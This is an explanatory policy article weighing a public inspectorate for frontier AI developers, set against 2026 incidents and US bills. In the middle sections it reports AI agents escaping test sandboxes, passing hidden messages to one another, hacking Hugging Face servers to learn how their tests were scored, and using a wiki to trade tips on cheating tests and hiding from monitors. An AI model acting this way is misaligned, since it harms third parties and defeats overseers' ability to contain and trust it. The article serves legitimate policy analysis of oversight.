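# A Public Body with Power to Inspect Frontier AI Developers: The Case For and Against

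## What would an AI safety body with inspection powers be?

An AI safety body with inspection powers is a public authority that can examine the companies building the most capable AI systems, with or without their consent, and can order them to stop when it finds danger. Several governments already run bodies that test AI models, mostly by agreement with the companies. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and some of the companies themselves have argued over how much more power a safety body should have. They most often compare it to the regulators that approve new medicines and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

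"AI safety" broadly means reducing the risks from AI. In *AI safety*, a briefing for British members of parliament, Rough (2026) says these risks include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and, more contentiously, future systems that people cannot control. Researchers still disagree about how likely each of these is.

### Frontier developers and the life of a model

The body would inspect frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model can write, program or solve problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so models drop out of the category as newer ones overtake them. A firm that only builds products on someone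 else's model is not a frontier developer. That leaves very few companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought that governments could concentrate on five to ten worldwide.

A law needs a more precise test for frontier AI than "near the best". Brundage and colleagues would use capability, because it bears most directly on risk. Belfield would use compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, because governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained. He gives 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold. The choice depends a good deal on when the body intervenes. There is no capability to measure before training, so a body that acts then has to use compute or a similar measure.

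Training takes months and much of a company's computing power. Internal deployment often follows, in which the developer's own staff use the model, for instance to write code, before the public can. The company may then release the model through a service it controls, or as an open-weight model, which means publishing the model's numbers so that anyone can run and alter it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Use after release also needs monitoring, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

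AI systems can cause harm while a developer is still testing them, as well as after release. Rough recounts that in the summer of 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model broke out of the environment in which the company was testing them, got online, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, and tried to hide what they had done. A check on public products would not have covered the internal test where this began.

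### What a state adds

A "sovereign-scale" body has the legal authority and resources of a state, or of several states together. A developer's safety team has no such authority, and it works for the company whose product it is judging. A private auditor is outside the company but needs a contract to get access, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such audits. A state can compel access, and it also holds secret information relevant to the evaluations. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for what is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions, since these require very sensitive knowledge.

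A state-backed body does not necessarily have power over companies, though. The same ministers wrote that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

People use the vocabulary of this subject loosely, so some definitions are useful:

- An **evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as giving it a practice network to break into.
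- An **audit** is a check by an outside party of whether a developer's claims and practices meet a stated standard.
- An **inspection** is an examination of a developer's premises, records, staff and systems under legal authority, with or without the developer's consent.
- **Licensing** is a rule that forbids an activity until a public body approves it.

An inspector may well run evaluations, and so may an auditor. The difference is that a developer can turn an auditor away.

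### The ladder of powers

Such a body might have the power, roughly from weakest to strongest, to ask for information, compel documents, test models, enter premises and interview staff, require changes, issue stop orders, and license in advance. A hypothetical case shows what each power adds.

Suppose a company, Northgate, has trained a model with the working name Osprey. Northgate's safety policy bars staff from using a model with strong hacking skills until the security team has sealed off the network it runs on. In March, Osprey scored above the policy's limit on a hacking test. A manager thought the test was unfair and ordered a narrower one, on which Osprey scored below the limit. Staff have used Osprey since then, and Northgate plans to release it in June.

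A body that can only ask for information writes to Northgate and gets back an accurate but limited summary stating that Osprey passed its hacking test. UK AISI has worked through voluntary cooperation of this kind. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that such cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ.

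With the power to compel documents, the body obtains the full test logs, which include both March scores. Northgate now breaks the law if it withholds either one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposes a standing duty of this kind, under which developers would report confidentially every quarter on how far AI has automated their own AI research. However, documents contain only what somebody at the company measured and wrote down.

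So the body tests Osprey itself. Its specialists have exercises that Northgate's staff have never seen and that draw on classified knowledge. Osprey completes most of them, which is good reason to believe the first March score. If Osprey had failed, the body would have learned less, because a test can miss an ability that the model has. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that evaluations may not reveal the limits of what a system can do, and said that the institute would not designate any system as safe. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce, already test models by agreement, whereas Northgate could not refuse a body with a legal power to test.

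Inspectors still learn little about what Northgate does with Osprey from testing a copy of it. When they enter the building and interview staff, they find that several hundred engineers have been using the model for weeks on a network with an open internet connection, and one of them explains how the second test came about. The inspectors can also check that they tested the version Northgate runs. Belfield would eventually send inspectors into data centres too, to compare the chips there with the company's usage reports, because a government also needs to know that nobody is secretly training a model.

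The powers described so far only let the body gain knowledge. With a power to require changes, it can make Northgate cut the internet connection, strengthen Osprey's safeguards and repeat the tests before June. A stop order is a binding order to halt a model's training, internal use or release. The body can use one if Northgate refuses to make the changes, or if nobody knows how to fix the problem. The order has to come in time. If Northgate has already published Osprey's weights, the order still binds Northgate but has no effect on copies that others have downloaded.

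Under a licensing rule, Northgate must wait for the body's approval before proceeding, whereas under every other power it may carry on until the body acts. The rule could apply to release or, as Belfield suggests for a later phase, to the training run, in which case Northgate would have had to make its case before training Osprey. A slow licensing body delays harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

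OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for US law, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could only recommend safeguards, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that the requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up.

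A legislature need not grant these powers in order. It could let a body issue stop orders but give it no right of entry, and the body would then have to decide about Osprey using only what Northgate chose to send. It could also leave some of the inspection to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that government approves to test or audit developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation would allow that if only government could impose binding consequences.

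### National and international forms

A national body can rely on its country's courts to enforce its orders, at least against companies within their jurisdiction. This limit is serious for most countries, because companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. An international body has only the authority its member states agree to give it.

An international body could inspect companies directly, or it could inspect whether states supervise their companies. In the first case, its staff would visit Northgate and test Osprey. In the second, they would visit Northgate's national regulator, ask for the file on Osprey and judge whether the regulator had done its work. The second approach requires far fewer people, but its findings can be no more reliable than the regulator's files. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor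 national regimes and later trial data centre inspections. Belfield also suggests that only countries in compliance should be able to import the most advanced chips.

Others use the same name for a body with much weaker powers. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would gather evidence, support common testing standards and help governments build regulatory capacity. The proposed agency would not license every model.

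### From 2023 to the present

The idea reached a wide public in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he proposed an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed independent audits and tests that a model must pass before deployment. The AI researcher Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines, and for a monitoring agency with authority to recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency and wanted existing regulators to police particular uses of AI.

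Six days later Altman and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about future systems far more capable than people in most fields. They expected the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for such efforts, an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. Models below a significant capability threshold would not need licences or audits. That November the British government launched its institute, which had a mandate to test models but could not compel developers to cooperate.

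Enthusiasm for licensing then faded. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of developments up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a growing consensus around a lighter approach, in which developers write and publish their own safety frameworks. The strictest American state bills failed, and the federal government's pre-release testing scheme of June 2026 is voluntary. OpenAI's chief executive asked for a licensing agency in 2023, but the company's 2026 blueprint proposed that the agency should not be able to approve or block a release.

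In the autumn of 2026 governments turned back towards compulsion, at least outside the United States. In October the British government tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). In November Australia announced plans for a regulator after an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme (iTnews, *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). It has set no date for the legislation, according to *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (EconoTimes, 2026). Eight days after Australia's announcement, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its list of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no statutory access to models, weak controls on training and internal deployment,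 and no power to halt deployment.

### The main claims on each side

Supporters of an inspection body argue that developers have a conflict of interest, because the people who decide whether a model is safe enough also gain from releasing it early. Outsiders cannot check that decision because much of the evidence is confidential, and a company that shares it voluntarily can stop doing so. Supporters also argue that some of the danger arises before release, and that independent scrutiny should not wait for a major disaster, as it did in many other industries.

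Opponents doubt that governments can recruit the necessary experts or move fast enough, and some would rely mainly on private auditors or existing regulators. Smith objects to how much discretion the British clause would give ministers, and fears that regulatory friction will delay access to the foreign models Britain depends on. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* raises the possibility of overlapping and conflicting national tests. Another worry is that a strict regime would restrict the developers within its reach while others carried on as before.

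## Why not rely on the developers' own testing and promises?

Developers already test their models, publish many of the results and promise to hold back models that they judge unsafe. Anyone who wants to compel them to accept inspectors has to explain why this is not enough. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Developers know far more about their models than anyone outside does.
2. People outside the company bear much of the harm when something goes wrong.
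3. Competition penalises a company that takes more care than its rivals.
4. Safety claims that nobody can check cannot earn trust.

If developers know more than the public about the risks and lose less when something goes wrong, they will tend to take bigger risks than the public would accept, and the public will have trouble noticing. Competition then discourages even managers who want to be careful, and a company's reassurances are of little use because nobody can confirm them. Any of these premises could be false, though, and the events of 2026 support some better than others.

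### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion began with research models that OpenAI was training in May and June 2026 and did not intend to release. The company ran them as agents, which carry out long series of actions on a computer by themselves, and tried to keep many of them apart from each other and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store, and then a way to get online. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed.

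The agents soon had a new message board. They were working on a set of hacking exercises, some of which may have been impossible, and by 11 July they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the research group Redwood Research later studied the records at OpenAI's request. They counted 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 that joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already worked out how to produce answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so they could pass the answers off as legitimate.

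Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it said so publicly a day later.

In the next few weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. On 4 September the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, described how AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German programming wiki. OpenAI admitted a day later that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had used the wiki for about two months to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors.

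*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. This total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone. Companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of an exercise that it could not solve any other way. The total is good evidence that developers do not fully control their models, but it is of little use for judging how dangerous the models are.

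### Who has the information, and who bears the harm

The July intrusion supports the premise about knowledge in an odd way. OpenAI held nearly all the records, but the victim announced the breach before OpenAI knew that it was involved. A developer therefore reliably has access to the evidence but may not have understood it. A duty to report break-ins would have produced no report until 20 July. An inspector with a right to read the logs might have made more of the warnings in May and June, but OpenAI's own specialists had the same opportunity, and an inspector would not obviously have done better.

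The wiki episode is a simpler example. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the agents abruptly stopped posting after the wiki received visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had found out and shut the agents down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

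Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the July intrusion to ask about similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer. The European Commission did receive a report about the wiki. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. OpenAI may have reported to the Commission because the Commission could compel it to, whereas the members of Congress had only asked. But the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have sent it only once the press had the story.

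The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. None of those affected had agreed to take part in an OpenAI test. In another incident, agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online.

But OpenAI suffered as well. The agents read 956 passwords and other secrets on its internal systems, the company delayed training runs, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena. A company that loses from its own accidents has some reason to prevent them. The premise about harm therefore holds to varying degrees, most strongly for disasters too large for the company ever to pay for.

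### Competition and self-restraint

Developers sometimes hold models back despite competition. In July OpenAI paused a model before release because the model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In September OpenAI paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

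The clearest case of a developer acting on its own safety tests is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 28 September 2026) reported that the company had dropped the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI made a real commercial sacrifice for safety by giving up the release of a flagship model in a close race.

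This is good evidence against the strong form of the premise, but weaker evidence that the public can rely on such decisions. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and chose what to reveal about them. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, OpenAI again made the final judgement that the model was safe enough, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026). OpenAI had also gone ahead with an earlier Astra model around the start of September, although its evaluations had found that the model's written reasoning had become substantially less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Holding back a release would not have prevented the July intrusion, which came mainly from a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

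Perhaps the best evidence that competition matters comes from the executives. Several of them called for slower development after the summer's incidents, and for stronger national and international rules. A company that could slow down without losing ground would have less need for a rule that also slows its rivals. (It might also want the rule because small competitors would find it harder to meet.)

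Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that restraint will last. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. Researchers and other staff said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. In reply, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security.

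The report's sources are anonymous, it gives no figure for "many", and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Still, the report is consistent with what senior people have said under their own names. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

Mills also found that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," but if that happened, inspection rules that begin at release would never cover the most capable models.

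### Claims that nobody can check

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers. Many relevant details are confidential for good reason, and others mean little to non-experts. Companies' published reports rarely show exactly how they ran a test, whether the result holds in other conditions, or whether they softened or withheld bad findings. The imaginary Northgate's summary of Osprey's hacking test, for example, was accurate but left out the first score.

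Unchecked claims can earn some trust. Anthropic published its model's escape attempts even though they were unflattering to the company, and people reasonably give it some credit for that. But that trust depends on readers believing they have heard about most of the bad results, which is harder when a company has just admitted to keeping quiet about one.

Advocates of inspection also sometimes overstate what the premise supports. It shows that someone independent should check, and Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the checking. The state has to compel access only if companies will not grant enough voluntarily. The July investigation is a useful test of whether they will. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The resulting 91-page analysis corrected the common account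 of why the agents had attacked, and METR called the arrangement an "excellent precedent".

Voluntary access produced real findings, but OpenAI, the company under investigation, decided which questions the reviewers could ask. They had a few days on site and could look only at the week of 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the agents' continuing intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the developer's goodwill for future access.

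### Published frameworks and incident reports

Few opponents of an inspectorate want to rely on promises alone. Many would require developers to say publicly how they manage risk and then hold them to it, as California, New York and Illinois now do. All three states require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). Developers that use very large amounts of computing to train their models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

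California's law, SB 53, came first. It concerns catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), developers must also send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. The law thus covers internal deployment and attaches some legal risk to breaking a promise that was previously voluntary.

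The best argument for this approach is that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for that reason. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report written a year after SB 53 passed, makes a similar case. Governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies get some power to verify their claims.

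In its first year, California's SB 53 has relied more on developers' promises than on checking whether they keep them. The law sets no standard that a developer's safety framework must meet, so a company can comply by following a weak one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the state would not say whether it was investigating, according to Fortune (2026).

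California said that the July intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A law that doesn't cover a break-in by hundreds of agents will also leave out many of the near misses that a regulator could learn from. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but say that California must get fuller information about serious incidents and build up its capacity to evaluate models.

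Even a reported incident may not be investigated. LaRoche points out that the state laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. State attorneys general can fill part of this gap. Duball (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October, just as developers were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory framework from the White House. So a state can already compel a developer to hand over records, but California's subpoena came more than two months after the harm.

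Twenty organisations told the leaders of the US Senate in a letter on 16 September that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asks for safety standards set by government and compulsory independent audits, but not for an inspectorate.

### Courts and insurers

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. A company that expects to pay in full has a reason to take care without any official telling it how. A lawsuit can also force the company to hand over documents it would never publish.

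Legal liability works poorly for the largest risks, because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a developer will earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model in June instead of September, but the early release carries a one in a thousand chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. Three more months of work would remove that risk. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the developer should wait. But if the whole company is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It can therefore expect to gain $1 billion by releasing in June, even if the courts work perfectly.

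Courts can act only if victims sue, and victims may not. OpenAI had admitted responsibility, which gave Hugging Face an unusually clear case, but its chief executive was not suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he instead asked for complete records of the agents' activity and $100 million worth of computing power, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. California could have made suits easier, but lawmakers dropped liability provisions from SB 53 after industry lobbying, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

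Insurance could give private insurers a reason to inspect AI developers. An insurer that pays for accidents will want evidence of safe practice, and it can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. Yet insurers have been asking regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle these requests quickly and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover. Without some such requirement, the company that most needs an insurer's scrutiny can go uninsured. Policies also limit payouts, so insurance does not solve the problem of damage too large to pay for.

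### Whistleblowers and private auditors

Employees can reveal what a company has chosen not to write down or publish. Much of what the public knows about the wiki episode and about doubts over unreleased models came from staff who spoke anonymously to reporters. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers and lets those who win a case recover their lawyers' fees. But late amendments narrowed who the law covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Whistleblowing also depends on employees understanding what they see. In May, OpenAI staff saw an agent using the message board, but the people who handled the July outage did not realise what it meant.

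Private audit comes closest to inspection. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors confidential access to models, training processes and governance records, and would let them interview staff. They grade audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Government inspectors would face the same technical limits, though a right of entry would remove some organisational ones. Their tests could also cause accidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had exceeded the intended limits of tests run by two outside partners, and UK AISI has reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked a real software project during an AISI test.

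Illinois requires an independent audit every year, so developers can no longer refuse one. This shows that audits can be compulsory without a public inspectorate. But a yearly audit is infrequent when findings can go out of date within weeks, and it is unclear how independent an auditor can be of a client that pays it.

California has so far kept audits voluntary. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that the bill SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations, and that an audit will count as relevant evidence, though not as proof, if someone later sues the developer. The state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for approving auditors. On 18 September, after the summer's incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up this work. He also asked them for recommendations on compulsory verification, auditors stationed inside the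 companies, and "kill switches" to shut models down.

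## What could a United States federal body do to a developer?

As of early December 2026, no federal agency in the United States has a general legal power to enter a frontier developer's premises, test its models without consent or forbid a release. Members of Congress have written several bills that would create such powers, but none has become law. The White House has nevertheless restricted particular models this year, without publishing the rules it applies.

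### Voluntary testing and CAISI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June. An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind private companies only where an existing statute lets the president do so. This one led to a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The White House finalised the framework in August but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

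CAISI's job is to assess new models, but no statute establishes it, so an administration can rename, shrink or redirect it without asking Congress. The Biden administration set it up by executive order in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rebranded it as CAISI in June 2025, according to the news site FedScoop. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older name is still common.

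The change in who supervises the staff matters more than the change of name. Officials recently asked the staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press story, adds that the "tiny" division has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A company that dislikes a test result may now be able to complain to a political office, though the new arrangement need not change any result. Outsiders can no longer read the research and judge for themselves.

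### The accord and the SI Force

On 29 September, Trump signed an AI safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord contained four commitments but no dates, and it still has no penalties, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

The White House then unveiled a task force, the Super Intelligence Force or "SI Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that it adopted a charter in mid-October. A charter can set a task force's membership and work, but it cannot oblige a private company to do anything. The task force would need a statute or the company's agreement for that.

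So far it has worked by agreement. On 3 December the six companies accepted a timetable, described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

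The timetable sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor later gets to see very little. The accord does give the public a few dated promises to check, which the September version did not.

### Restraining models without a licensing law

The government has been stricter with individual models. In July, Representative Ted Lieu pointed to recent White House clampdowns on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, an article on his website. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet*, in their newsletter Transformer, that a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

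The federal government could use export law to stop a worldwide release, even though no law requires approval for the release itself. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad, and the government reportedly sent Anthropic a letter about export licences. Softer pressure can also work. A frontier developer may want government contracts, export permission and a sympathetic hearing when Congress writes the rules, which gives it good reasons to accept a "voluntary" delay.

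Critics object mainly that outsiders don't know the criteria. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the testing process remained confidential. By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit and the advocacy group Protect Democracy was attacking the framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The allegation was that officials could use the framework to hide corruption or the manipulation of AI models. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), a critique of the executive order, argues that the public should not have to accept AI outputs on "institutional faith".

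Some of the secrecy is reasonable. A hacking test loses much of its value once developers can train a model on it, and tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons may draw on classified knowledge. But the government could say what level of danger leads it to object, who decides, and how a company can appeal, without revealing the test questions. Until it does, a developer cannot know in advance what it has to show, and no one else can tell whether two companies with similar models got similar treatment.

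### From the FRONTIER Act to the December bills

The first of this year's main bills, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June. The draft would have given CAISI a basis in statute and authorised $100 million a year for it for three years, but CAISI's guidelines would have stayed voluntary. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and five cosponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes it as "a visibility bill at heart", to which the sponsors had added a strong means of enforcement.

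How much the government could see would depend on the developer's size. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the government about critical safety incidents. These include loss of control over a model, regardless of how much damage it causes. California, by contrast, decided that the Hugging Face intrusion was too minor for its own law to cover. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.

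Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must retain an independent verification organisation. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license these organisations, which could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. The summary lists no right to enter premises or interview staff.

Under the revenue test, a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train one of the most capable models in the world without having to hire a verification organisation. The under secretary could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary describes no power to lower them.

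The verification organisation would judge whether a developer has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about that. The strongest power is a separate one for emergencies, which lets the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if he or she finds an "imminent catastrophic risk".

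Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who worked on the July bill, has since revised it. The new version still relies on independent verification organisations and has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not put his name to the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

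The SAFE AI Act would come closest to inspection. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on 19 November and, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Under such a rule, Northgate's own second test of Osprey would not have been enough.

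SAFE would also regulate the speed of development. CAISI could require companies to state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which models build better models without people in charge. No other proposal directly addresses that danger. This power is also the hardest to use well, because CAISI would first have to measure how fast capabilities are growing.

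Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce licensing for releases, with independent verification organisations doing the testing. He introduced the bill on 3 December, according to his press release, having argued in September for compulsory independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

Two other bills show how differently Congress could divide the powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced systems. The Department of Homeland Security could then order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill is mainly about stopping a model, and someone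 else would have to discover that the model was dangerous.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would require developers to give a federal testing programme whatever it asked for before deploying a model. This could include code, training data and weights, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A company that refused could not deploy. But the ban would apply only to companies that didn't cooperate, so a developer that handed everything over could deploy despite an alarming test result without breaking that particular rule.

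### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI evaluations compulsory but purely advisory, and it assumes that private assessors will do other parts of the work. The Institute for Security and Technology questioned this reliance on private assessors in its comments on the blueprint. There are only about five frontier labs, and nobody has yet built the private industry that would assess them. A government team might be faster and more independent.

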